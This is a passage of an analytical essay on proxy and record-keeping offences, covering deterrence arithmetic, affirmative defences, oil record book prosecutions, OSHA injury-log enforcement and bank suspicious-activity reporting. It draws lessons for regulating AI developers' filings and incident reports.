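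Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a town's residents are potential burglars. Each would do $5,000 of harm without a law on burglars' tools. With the law, each would attempt $4,000 of harm, and the police would stop a tenth of that. The law therefore reduces harm from $50 to $36 per resident, a gain of $14. If law-abiding residents lose $5 each and enforcement costs $4 per resident, the law costs about $9 per resident and is worth having. If the legislature then adds ordinary screwdrivers to the list and the loss to each law-abiding resident rises to $15, the cost rises to about $19 per resident. The law then does more harm than good, unless the longer list also prevents more burglaries.

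The same comparison explains why Bystranowski and Mungan are fairly comfortable with the cash declaration. Customs officers already search luggage, so looking for cash adds little expense, and an honest traveller only has to fill in a form. Bystranowski and Mungan also show that even a tiny penalty can be worthwhile if the offence lets the police prevent enough crime. They offer no measurements of real laws, so legislators can use their model mainly to identify what to find out first: how many honest people the rule will affect, how easily offenders can avoid it, and how often it will help the police intervene early. A regulator that uses training compute as a sign of danger needs the same information.

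### Letting defendants show that they did no harm

To protect honest people, Bystranowski and Mungan propose an affirmative defence, which the accused has to establish. An official charged with accepting a gift, for example, could escape conviction by showing that the giver received no favour in return. The prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the official accepted the gift.

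The legislature could then choose how strong the official's proof must be. If it demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt, few guilty officials would escape, but many innocent ones would also fail, because it is hard to prove that no secret bargain existed. If it required only that the defence be more likely true than not, more innocent officials would succeed, along with some guilty ones. The lightest burden would require only enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt. Even this would help prosecutors, because an official who offered no evidence would lose. The official is also usually the person who can most easily explain the gift.

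The law in Benton's case already let defendants account for their tools, as the proposal would, and the court objected to exactly that. Bystranowski and Mungan reply that the Supreme Court has since been more permissive. In 1977 it allowed New York to make a murder defendant prove extreme emotional disturbance to reduce the charge to manslaughter, because the state's law made the disturbance a defence and did not make its absence an element of the crime. A law may therefore survive because of how it is worded, which is weak evidence that it is fair.

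Illinois's supreme court faced the problem in *People v. Wright* (2000). State auditors had inspected a car-parts recycling business, and prosecutors had charged its owner with two counts of possessing a stolen vehicle and 27 counts of failing to keep records. The court struck down the record-keeping offence because someone could knowingly fail to keep the records and still be innocent of anything worse. A dissent argued that the records had an obvious link to the law's purpose and that Illinois had required such businesses to keep them since 1956. An affirmative defence might have satisfied both sides, because an honest owner with poor records could have shown where the cars came from.

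Such a defence would be harder to write for AI developers. A developer that missed a filing deadline would have to show that its model was safe, so the court would have to decide the question of danger that the filing rule was meant to avoid. The burden of proof would at least fall on the developer, which has most of the evidence. A narrower defence, for an honest mistake that the developer corrected promptly, would be easier to judge but would not depend on whether the model was safe.

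### A worked example for AI developers

The economic argument becomes clearer with a simple formula for marginal deterrence:

extra expected penalty = p × S + (u − s) × d × F

In the first part, p is the chance that an unsafe firm pays a penalty for the core harm itself, and S is the size of that penalty. In the second part, an unsafe firm breaks the record rule with probability u and a safe firm with probability s. The regulator detects a breach with probability d and imposes a fine F. Only the difference between u and s matters, as in the earlier example of late reports. Bystranowski and Mungan similarly assume in their model that the state punishes offenders more often than innocent people.

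The following figures are invented. Suppose an unsafe firm has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion for the harm. Half of all unsafe firms break the record rule, compared with a tenth of safe firms. The regulator detects 80% of breaches and fines each one $1 million. The two parts are then:

- penalty for the harm: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million
- penalty for the records: (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.8 × $1 million = $320,000

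The record rule adds about 3% to existing deterrence. A firm that could save $12 million by skipping safety work would still skip it.

If the harm is so hard to prove that the chance of the large penalty falls below about one in 3,100, the record fine becomes the larger part of the deterrent, but only because the expected large penalty has shrunk. If the chance is zero, the whole deterrent is $320,000, less than a large developer might spend on one safety test.

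Suppose that unsafe firms hire better compliance staff and break the record rule only 12% of the time, without making their models any safer. The record part falls by 95%, to (0.12 − 0.1) × 0.8 × $1 million, or $16,000. The regulator would see far fewer violations and might conclude that its rule was working. This is a simple form of distortion, and firms can do it more easily when the paperwork is more predictable.

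The other problem is over-inclusion. Among 90 safe firms and 10 unsafe ones, the original figures imply that an average of nine safe firms and five unsafe ones break the rule. An unsafe firm is five times as likely to break it, but about 64% of the fines still fall on safe firms because there are so many more of them. After the unsafe firms improve their paperwork, the safe firms' share rises to 88%. The public could then learn almost nothing from a fine about which firms were dangerous.

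Raising the fine helps only at a high price. For the record part to match the $10 million penalty for harm, each fine would have to be about $31 million, and every safe firm would then expect to pay $2.5 million for ordinary mistakes. If unsafe firms had already improved their paperwork, the fine would have to be $625 million.

Courts may also reject a very large penalty for a paperwork offence. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in undeclared cash, some of it in a suitcase with a false bottom. He said the money was to repay a lawful loan. The government tried to confiscate all of it, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate to a failure to report. Bystranowski criticises the majority for not asking how often innocent travellers commit this offence. He suggests that a harsh penalty may be justified if almost everyone who hides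 that much cash is a criminal.

A record rule can deter much more if it raises the chance of proving the harm. With the same figures, raising that chance from 1% to 1.1% adds $1 million to the expected penalty for unsafe conduct, more than three times what the record fines add. An incident report that leads inspectors to a dangerous model may therefore deter more than any fine for failing to send it. The formula also leaves out the harm that inspectors prevent by arriving early.

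### The moral dispute

Many philosophers of criminal law object to proxy offences whatever the economics. Retributivists believe that the state should punish only people who deserve it, and a proxy offence will catch some who don't. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that if the suspicious act makes the main crime practically certain, the prosecutor can use it to prove that crime and does not need a separate offence. If the act leaves real doubt, he argues, the separate offence is a way round the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Moore also objects to punishing harmless conduct so that the police can act early, which he writes "gives liberty a strong kick in the teeth right at the start". Douglas Husak thinks it deeply unjust to convict people for doing something that merely suggests a crime.

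Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, reject several of the usual justifications for proxy crimes. They think there are better remedies for vague laws. People may not know that a harmless act is illegal, the punishment may not match how blameworthy they are, and the state may punish them more than once for the same act. Alexander and Ferzan also deny that proxy crimes are simply preventive measures like walls and speed bumps, which do not give anyone a criminal record.

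Doron Teichman sees the same offences as a response to uncertain evidence. Courts normally choose between full punishment and none, even though the evidence against defendants varies in strength. In *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (2018), he argues that criminal law already softens this choice by setting lighter penalties where guilt of the worse crime is less certain. Driving with an open bottle of whisky in the car, for example, may carry a lighter penalty than proven drunk driving. If legislators must lower the standard of proof, Moore would prefer them to do so openly. But a court might then have to announce that a defendant was "70% guilty", which would damage public confidence in convictions.

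Laws that require people to report crimes can serve the same purpose. According to *Evidentiary Graded Punishment* (2024), prosecutors use these laws mainly against suspected accomplices whose part in the crime is hard to prove. A suspect convicted of failing to report the crime receives a lighter sentence than an accomplice would.

*Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) gives the broadest defence of punishing a stand-in. It points out that every court makes mistakes, because even proof beyond reasonable doubt is not certainty. New York once made it a crime to sell magazines without covers, because dishonest sellers returned the covers for a refund and then sold the rest. Suppose a court is 99% sure that a shopkeeper sold such magazines, and 99% of such sales are fraudulent. The chance of punishing someone who did nothing wrong is then about 2% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), compared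 with 1% for an ordinary crime. Schauer and Zeckhauser see the added risk as more of the same kind of error courts already make, which a legislature can weigh against the benefits. They add that clear notice makes the rule fairer, because an honest shopkeeper who knows about it can avoid punishment by not selling the magazines.

Their argument is strong when the proxy is as reliable as they assume. New York's highest court still struck down the magazine law, because an innocent seller might be convicted under it. The argument is much weaker when most violators are harmless. In the example of the 100 AI firms, only 36% of the fines fell on unsafe firms, and safe firms made clerical mistakes despite clear notice.

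Bystranowski describes a model by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow in which a stricter standard of proof could, in theory, increase the number of wrongful convictions if it led enough additional honest people to do something suspicious. If 100 honest people do something suspicious and courts convict 10% of them, ten innocent people are convicted. If a stricter standard halves the conviction rate but raises the number of honest people who take the risk to 300, 15 are convicted. Retributivists would still object to convicting any one of them on weaker evidence, because they care about what the state does to each defendant and not only about the total.

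Some of these objections are weaker when the defendant is a company and the penalty is a fine. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people are more willing to accept imperfect rules for institutions, which deal with the regulator repeatedly and so gain from some errors and lose from others. A large company can also read the rules and pay someone to follow them. If it knowingly ignores a cheap and reasonable reporting duty, it arguably deserves some blame even when it has nothing to hide. But that blame alone does not justify treating the company as dangerous, which a fine high enough to deter dangerous firms would do.

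## Ships' oil record books: prosecuting the false log when the spill cannot be proved

Oil from a ship's machinery mixes with water in the bottom of the hull, and the crew has to remove this bilge water before it reaches the engines. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, lets them pump it into the sea only if it contains at most 15 parts per million of oil. They can run it through a filter called an oily water separator, or store it and have a port take it away. Both cost money, so some engineers fit a "magic pipe", which bypasses the separator and dumps the waste overboard.

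Nobody from outside the ship is likely to see an engineer illegally discharge oil in mid-ocean. Even a good witness may not help American prosecutors if the ship is registered abroad. Under MARPOL, the country of registration, known as the flag state, deals with violations on the high seas. The United States can send that country its evidence, but it can prosecute a foreign ship only for violations in American ports and waters.

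### The oil record book

MARPOL also requires large ships to keep an oil record book. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described it in *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024) as a running log of transfers between tanks, discharges of bilge water and failures of the filter. The crew must make each entry without delay. The officer in charge signs the entry, and the captain signs each completed page.

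The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which Congress passed in 1980 to apply the MARPOL convention, makes it a felony to knowingly violate the convention or the Coast Guard's regulations. One regulation requires ships to "maintain" an oil record book. Prosecutors treat arriving in an American port with a book known to be false as a breach of this rule, which gives them an offence on American territory. In a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2016), a chief engineer had dumped bilge water in international waters. The act did not allow prosecutors to charge him with the dumping, so they charged him over the record book. In its guidance, the U.S. Coast Guard tells officers to concentrate on the date when the crew presented the book to inspectors, even if the false entry dates from earlier in the voyage.

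### The Caribbean Princess

In August 2013 Christopher Keays, a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess, found that colleagues had used a magic pipe off the coast of England. He photographed it, resigned when the ship reached Southampton, and reported it to the British coastguard agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*, the crew had discharged about 4,227 gallons of oily waste while running clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment to create a digital record of a lawful discharge.

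Senior engineers then removed the pipe and ordered the crew to lie. The chief engineer called a sham meeting about the allegations, where he held up a sign reading "LA is listening". He did this because the room had a recording device and the company's headquarters were near Los Angeles. British officials gave the Coast Guard photographs taken before and after the pipe was removed. American inspectors boarded the ship in New York that September, and some of the crew lied to them too. In March 2014 investigators in Houston found a second device, a valve that crew members had described to them, with black oil inside.

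The company, Princess Cruise Lines, admitted that the ship had been dumping waste since 2005. Investigators also found illegal practices on four other Princess ships. The chief engineer had told his subordinates that unloading the waste in port cost too much and that his superior on shore would not want to pay. None of the discharges appeared in the oil record books, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*. In December 2016 Princess agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies, and in April 2017 a judge in Miami imposed a $40 million penalty and five years of probation. During probation, an outside company would audit the ships of Princess's parent, Carnival, and a court-appointed monitor would oversee them.

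Fines under the ship-pollution act made up only $2 million of the penalty, at $500,000 for each of four counts. Princess would probably have paid much less if it had been charged under that act alone.

### What it means to maintain a book

Defendants have mostly argued that any offences took place at sea, where the United States has no authority over foreign ships. Kun Yun Jho was chief engineer of the Pacific Ruby, a tanker registered in the Marshall Islands. Another engineer told the Coast Guard that the ship was discharging waste illegally and that Jho had tampered with its detection equipment. Inspectors boarded, discussed the record book with Jho, and concluded that the ship appeared to comply. They found evidence supporting the tip only at a later port call. Prosecutors then charged Jho and the shipowner, Overseas Shipholding Group, with eight record-book offences, one for each time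 the ship had entered an American port with a false book.

The trial judge dismissed those charges because he thought international law left them to the flag state. In *United States of America v. Kun Yun Jho* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed him. It read "maintain" as a duty to arrive with a book that is accurate "(or at least not knowingly inaccurate)". It reasoned that otherwise a foreign crew could escape the rule by falsifying the whole book just before reaching port. The court did not decide whether eight port calls amounted to eight separate offences.

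Ionia Management, a company based in Greece, made a narrower argument. The crew of its tanker Kriton had falsified the book at sea and only possessed it in American waters, and Ionia argued that maintaining a book meant no more than keeping possession of it. In *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, ruling that maintaining a record plainly means keeping it "reasonably complete and accurate", and upheld a fine of $4.9 million.

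Five federal appeal courts now take this view. Judge N. Randy Smith, dissenting in *Korotkiy*, thought they were all wrong. He pointed out that a separate clause of the regulation requires full and prompt entries. A crew breaks that clause at sea, when it fails to record a discharge, and under MARPOL such violations go to the flag state. The majority replied that maintaining a record book means keeping it accurate, not merely preserving it, as an accountant who promises to maintain a company's books promises correct figures.

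Smith's argument about jurisdiction is serious, because prosecutors are using the oil record book to pursue conduct they could not otherwise charge. But the method avoids the main fault of Al Capone's tax case, because prosecutors in an oil record case usually have to explain what the false entry was hiding.

### False records and missing records

The evidence against Denys Korotkiy, chief engineer of the cargo ship Donald, shows how much prosecutors can prove from a false log. From October 2019 to February 2022, the ship's oil record book showed transfers of about 5.8 gallons of oily bilge water a day. From March 22 to May 24, 2022, it showed none. At the earlier rate, about 370 gallons were unaccounted for, and the ship's alarm records showed that bilge water had risen dangerously high. After a crew member emailed the Coast Guard and told the captain he had done so, Korotkiy recorded two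 transfers on days when no alarm indicated a need for them.

A crew that dumps waste therefore has no safe way to fill in the book. An honest entry would avoid the American record-book charge, but it would give the Coast Guard a confession that it could send to the flag state. If the crew leaves the discharge out, the quantities may not add up. If it invents a lawful disposal, inspectors can check the entry against alarms, tank levels and equipment records. Crews that dump have a strong reason to break the record-keeping rule and careful crews have almost none, as the deterrence formula requires. Careful crews still make mistakes, but the felony covers only knowing violations, and the Coast Guard can deal with honest errors through civil penalties.

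A missing record proves much less than a false one. A captain may have lost a page by accident, and an AI developer may file an incident report two days late because someone was on holiday. Neither breach results from a danger, so neither is good evidence of one. The nearest equivalent to a false oil log would be a developer's report that a model had passed a safety test when the developer's own computer logs recorded a failure. To catch this, a regulator would need access to the logs and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

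Comparing records fails when the crew has falsified both. On the Caribbean Princess, the seawater trick produced a digital record that matched the false log. In another case Smith discussed, the book agreed with the data stored in the ship's oil meter because the crew had bypassed the meter. He also noted that none of the leading appeals had begun with a discrepancy in the book. Most had begun with information from the crew. The majority replied that the cases that reach appeal may not be typical, but these examples suggest that inspectors often need someone to tell them where to look.

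### Paying the crew to come forward

Few people can do that. Regulators say an engine room has a staff of six to eight, according to the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy site. The blog also reports that a Justice Department official said most cases now come from whistleblowers.

Congress gave these people a financial reason to speak. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* allows a judge to award up to half of a fine under the ship-pollution act to whoever provided information leading to the conviction. Keays received $1 million, half of the $2 million in fines that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Concerning Whistleblower Award* (2017) attributed to the act. In an earlier case, twelve people shared half of a $10.5 million fine on Overseas Shipholding Group, an average of $437,500.

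A large reward could tempt sailors to invent or stage a violation. The German operator of the MSC Uruguay accused four crew members, who had sent the Coast Guard a letter and a videotape, of sabotaging the ship for revenge and "a huge reward". The government replied that it had found no sign of improper motives, and that the crew members' account matched the video, the magic pipe, the tank and alarm logs, and the confessions of two engineers. In *United States of America v. Reederei Karl Schlueter GmbH & Co. KG* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania awarded each of the four $125,625. Physical evidence of this kind makes a false accusation risky, but it may not expose a sailor who lets the dumping continue until he has a good video.

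The four men's lawyer told the court that they could no longer find work as merchant seamen. If that was true, the award had to replace years of wages. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers against retaliation, but that kind of protection may be of little use to a sailor whose next employer is in another country.

### Witnesses held in port

Some sailors who helped prosecutors have complained about the government as well as their employers. In 2017 Jaroslav Hornof, a Czech crew member of the Marguerita, found that someone had altered the ship's pollution controls so that dirty bilge water flowed into the sea. He collected photographs and videos and reported the problem to the chief engineer, the captain and finally the operator, MST. MST was already on probation for environmental crimes and had to report violations on its ships, so it told the American authorities.

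*Hornof v. United States* (2024), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, describes what happened next. When the ship reached Portland, Maine, officials confined Hornof and two crewmates aboard for nine days. They then moved the three men to a hotel as potential witnesses, under an agreement that MST had signed but the sailors had not. After Hornof's mother-in-law died and he asked for his passport, prosecutors obtained a warrant for his arrest as a material witness. He left the country in mid-September, about ten weeks after arriving.

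The three men sued the government for false imprisonment, among other things. According to TradeWinds, a shipping news outlet, the trial judge called the detention "a significant hardship" but not outrageous conduct. He found that the officials had acted within their authority, and the appeal court agreed. Prosecutors needed the testimony, since foreign sailors might never return for a trial. But recording it took only two days in September, which suggests that they could have sent the men home weeks earlier.

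The men also nearly lost their reward. When they returned to testify, they learned that prosecutors were negotiating a plea deal that included no charge under the ship-pollution act and so would have left no fine to share. They objected, and the parties revised the deal. Hornof received $225,000 and the others $12,500 each. A whistleblower's reward can depend on which charge the prosecutor chooses.

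Shipowners also object to the detentions. The Coast Guard may refuse to release a ship until the owner agrees to support the crew members who stay behind as witnesses. Winston & Strawn's *Court Upholds Broad Coast Guard Authority in Maritime Pollution Investigations* describes defendants who argued that making them pay detained crew members violated their right against self-incrimination. The arrangement puts pressure on owners, but without it the sailors would be stranded without pay.

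Owners also dislike being responsible for what engineers do thousands of miles away. In *Ionia*, the court refused to make prosecutors prove that a company lacked an effective compliance programme, so an owner with a good programme can be guilty because of a dishonest engineer. This is harsh, but it gives owners a reason to check on their engineers. The Maritime Executive's *Winston & Strawn*, a briefing from the same law firm, called the ruling "essentially a strict liability standard". That overstates it, because somebody must still have known that the book was false, and on the Kriton the chief engineers had ordered the dumping.

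### Whether ships dump less

The later conduct of convicted companies is discouraging. Ionia was on probation from a 2004 conviction when the Kriton's crew dumped its waste. The U.S. Department of Justice said at least 968 tons were unaccounted for in the ship's books, and that Ionia had also submitted false compliance checklists required by its probation. In September 2026, *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the manager and the owner of the container ship MSC Samira III had also pleaded guilty to concealing discharges.

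Carnival's probation shows how a company under closer inspection can try to influence the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* describes undisclosed teams that Carnival sent to prepare ships before independent audits, partly to avoid bad findings. After the judge ordered Carnival to stop, it soon started a second undisclosed programme. Staff on two ships falsified environmental training records. The company also asked the Coast Guard to redefine what counted as a serious failure, although the government had already rejected the idea. In 2019 it paid another $20 million.

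Princess paid $1 million more in 2022 because it had not set up an independent office for internal investigations. In a letter quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*, the monitor and the auditor blamed a culture that avoided information that was "negative, uncomfortable, or threatening to the company".

There are also signs of real improvement. After the investigation began, Princess upgraded the separators and oil monitors on every ship in its fleet, which should make lawful disposal easier. MST itself reported the Marguerita, although its probation gave it little choice. The auditors who found Carnival's later violations were on its ships because of the first conviction.

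These cases cannot show whether total dumping fell, because prosecutors learn only about the ships they catch. Fewer cases could mean cleaner ships or fewer informants. Owners might also send their worst ships to countries that do not prosecute false logs, which would move the pollution without reducing it. A better test would use aerial or satellite surveys to compare oil slicks on routes to American ports with those on other routes, before and after prosecutions became common.

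## Injury logs and suspicious-activity reports: how penalties change what gets recorded

A ship's engineer falsifies the oil record book because he has dumped oil. Employers and banks may instead distort their records because of how the authorities use them. In the 1980s, American factories could avoid a full safety inspection if their logs showed few injuries, so they had a reason to leave some out. Banks have a reason to report too much, because they can be fined for failing to report a money launderer but not for reporting an honest customer.

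### Proving a hazard or proving a gap in the log

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) usually cites employers for breaking a specific rule, such as one requiring guardrails. If no rule covers a danger, OSHA can use the general duty clause of its 1970 founding act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must then prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible remedy would have reduced it.

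A worker's death may not be enough to prove that a hazard existed. In August 2012 a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed on his first day with a roofing company in Ohio. His body temperature had reached 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause, and a judge upheld the citation. In 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, cancelled the citation. According to its decision, *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.*, the air temperature was about 82°F when the man collapsed, and the heat had been in the lowest official warning band for at most two hours. The commissioners also refused to treat the heat stroke as evidence of a heat hazard. The man had congestive heart failure, which the company did not know about and could not lawfully ask about.

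According to The National Law Review, OSHA proved a heat hazard in a later case against the Postal Service but did not prove that there was a feasible remedy. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* reports that the clause accounted for only about 900 of the nearly 62,000 violations OSHA cited in fiscal year 2018, or 1.5%. One former OSHA lawyer gave lifting as an example of the difficulty, since the agency would have to say at what weight, and after how many lifts, the work becomes a hazard.

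A recordkeeping case looks much easier to prove. Under 1980s rules, an employer had six working days to log any injury that required more than first aid, kept someone off work or restricted what they could do. If a nurse's file shows that a worker had stitches and the log has no matching entry, the employer has broken the rule.

### Using the log to decide whom to inspect

In the early 1980s OSHA began checking a factory's injury log before deciding whether to inspect the factory. The inspector calculated how many injuries per 100 full-time workers had led to lost or restricted workdays. If the rate was below the national average for manufacturing, the inspector could leave without looking at the machinery.

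When Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the policy, the average was 4.2. A factory with 500 workers and 22 such injuries would have had a rate of 4.4, which would have triggered a full inspection. Leaving out two injuries would have lowered the rate to 4.0, below the average. The omission carried little risk. Until 1983 OSHA had generally treated a set of missing entries as one violation and proposed a penalty of $100 or less. According to GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988), OSHA cited only eight employers for significant recordkeeping violations in 1984 and 1985 combined, with initial penalties totalling $17,000.

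Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, tested whether employers responded to this incentive by comparing how reported injury rates changed after 1981 in states and industries with and without the policy. Among 3,059 factories that OSHA had not inspected, they found that reported rates fell by 5% to 14% where the policy could apply. Some of that fall may reflect fewer injuries, since a factory could also keep its rate down by preventing them.

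Audits gave more direct evidence of unrecorded injuries. In 1987 OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics visited 200 employers in two states and used medical records, compensation claims and interviews with workers to reconstruct what the logs should have contained. They found recordkeeping violations at 75% of the employers, and 23% had left out injuries that counted towards the rate. Another study found incomplete logs at half of 40 employers in the chemical industry. Neither study used a national sample. Ordinary inspections that year found recordkeeping violations only 8% of the time, and GAO thought most of those were for having no log at all. Missing entries take more work to find than a missing log. The audits took an average of 40 hours each, compared with 10 for a typical targeted inspection.

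From 1986, OSHA fully inspected every tenth workplace whatever its injury rate, so GAO could also check what inspectors had been missing. Of 50 workplaces with below-average rates, 60% had at least one serious safety violation, compared with 76% of the 72 workplaces at or above the average. The injury rate was therefore some guide to danger, but not nearly good enough to justify leaving without a full inspection. Some of the low-rate employers with violations may have kept honest logs, because a broken guard can be dangerous for years before it hurts anyone.

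### Caterpillar's recording criteria

An employer can under-record injuries without forging anything. At a Caterpillar plant in Illinois, a company doctor decided which injuries went into the log. OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Caterpillar, Inc* notes that he first revised the criteria less than two months after OSHA announced its records-check practice in 1983. He made many more changes over the next two years. For example, he stopped recording some eye injuries if a nurse could easily remove the object with a cotton swab. He counted a recurring injury only if the employee had been lifting more than 60 pounds, a test he never wrote down.

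In 1986 the plant recorded 144 injuries and illnesses and omitted 167 others that belonged in the log, more than half the total. The doctor testified that he was trying to match other Caterpillar plants and that nobody had told him to reduce the numbers, but one of his memos predicted a significant decrease in recordable cases. Whatever his motives, the narrower definitions made the plant look safer without preventing any injuries.

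The case also shows that record violations are not always easy to prove. The plant's first-aid stations had 21,000 visits that year, and the two sides argued at a lengthy hearing over what counted as medical treatment. OSHA proposed a penalty of $4,000 for each of 170 omissions. A judge upheld 167 of them and cut the penalty to $1,000 each. The commission agreed that all 167 injuries belonged in the log but rejected the judge's finding that every omission was wilful. It set the total penalty at $25,625, or about $153 per injury.

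### Large fines and the dispute over paperwork

In 1986 OSHA changed its policy so that it could fine the worst offenders up to $10,000 for each unrecorded injury. Over the 21 months to September 1987 it proposed about $10 million in recordkeeping penalties against 65 employers.

Union Carbide was an early target. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fines against Union Carbide may signal tougher Reagan policy*, leaks at the company's chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, put six workers in hospital and sent 129 residents to the emergency room in August 1985. The following April, OSHA sought $1.38 million for 221 alleged violations there, 127 of which it called wilful. One of the 127 concerned workers who had to sniff for phosgene, a deadly gas, and most of the others concerned injury records. Union Carbide complained that most of the charges were about paperwork. Los Angeles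 Times' *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987) reported that the company settled these and another 335 alleged violations at a second plant for $408,500 in 1987. This was about 28% of what OSHA had originally sought.

OSHA's case against IBP, the largest American meatpacker, was more narrowly about records. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Meatpacker $2.59 Million* reported that OSHA had listed 1,038 unrecorded injuries and illnesses at one Nebraska plant. In a 1988 settlement with OSHA, IBP paid $975,000 to resolve those citations and others about safety and health.

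Union Carbide had a reasonable complaint, because people who had read about the gas leaks could easily have assumed that a record fine was a punishment for them. But incomplete logs keep inspectors away from dangerous workplaces. GAO found that nine employers with significant recordkeeping violations had earlier escaped a full inspection because their logs showed low injury rates. OSHA fined one of them $690,000 in 1986. Inspectors had twice left that employer after reading its log and had not fully inspected it since 1982.

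Honest logs can also help OSHA prove the core harm, because they may show that the employer knew about a hazard. In October 1988, OSHA fined another meatpacker, John Morrell, $4.33 million over dangerous working conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Meatpacker Fined for Safety Violations* (1988), the company's records showed that 880 of the plant's 2,000 employees had suffered repetitive-motion injuries within a year. OSHA said Morrell had known about the problem since 1984 and done nothing.

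A cynical manager comparing the two meatpackers might have concluded that a full log was more expensive than an incomplete one. To deter employers from hiding injuries, the fine has to be large enough, and OSHA has to find omissions often enough, to outweigh what an honest log would cost a dangerous employer. Employers who fixed the hazard would not have to choose between that cost and the risk of a fine for hiding injuries.

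The large fines did not last. A specialist quoted in Relias Media's *Willful record-keeping violations lead to major OSHA fines, offer lessons* described a "frenzy" of recordkeeping citations in the mid-1980s and "practically nothing" for much of the 1990s. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Reporting of Summary Injury and Illness Data* (2021) found that the number of citations fluctuated over 15 years, partly because a federal court had limited the time OSHA had to issue them. Under-recording continued, and *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017) describes a special OSHA programme on it from 2009 to 2012. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general was still finding gaps in employers' injury data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

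OSHA's more useful reform removed the reward for reporting a low injury rate. From March 1988, inspectors had to walk through the high-hazard areas of every workplace with a below-average rate, and inspect the whole workplace if they saw serious violations. Employers could still leave injuries out of their logs, but doing so would no longer keep inspectors out of those areas.

### Publicity about serious violations

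Better enforcement of recordkeeping makes it harder to tell whether workplaces are becoming safer. Employers tend to keep fuller logs after an inspection, the trade magazine ISHN explained, so recorded injuries may rise even when real injuries fall. For this reason, one study of randomly chosen inspections in California counted workers' compensation claims instead of logged injuries.

The effect of ordinary penalties seems to have weakened over time. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* estimates that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. OSHA imposed its first wave of large recordkeeping fines around 1987, but the estimated effect kept falling.

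Publicity worked much better, according to *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020). In 2009 OSHA's regional offices adopted a common policy of issuing a press release when an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs publicly. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicized the larger penalty. The study used this similarity to measure how publicity affected other workplaces.

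After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) put the reduction at 1.7 violations per workplace. He also found fewer inspections triggered by deaths or other very serious accidents. That drop is less likely to reflect underreporting, because an employer can leave a sprain out of a log far more easily than it can hide a death. The published study estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

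The press releases described hazards such as missing guardrails, so the public learned about the danger as well as the fine. But people also had to be able to act on this information. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that nearby workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson attributes this to bad publicity helping workers demand safer conditions, which they can do more effectively with a union.

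### Why banks report too much

American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. One rule requires them to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers avoid this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file whenever it considers something suspicious. The definition of "suspicious" is deliberately vague, to stop launderers from learning how to avoid being reported.

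A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a money launderer (AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million), but it isn't fined for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how this imbalance can lead banks to raise so many false alarms that their reports become useless.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its checks classify 90% of each kind correctly. The checks flag 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged transfer then has about an 8% chance of being laundering (90 out of 1,080), and an unflagged one about 0.1% (10 out of 8,920).

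The bank knows that its checks miss some laundering. If the government later proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. The bank will therefore report even an unflagged transfer if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government discovers it × fine > cost of filing a report

Suppose the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering and a report costs the bank $100 to file. If the fine is $500,000, the expected fine for not reporting an unflagged transfer is about $56, so the bank reports only the flagged ones. If the fine is $2 million, the expected fine rises to about $224, so the bank reports all 10,000 transfers. The bank switches from reporting only flagged transfers to reporting all of them at a fine of about $892,000.

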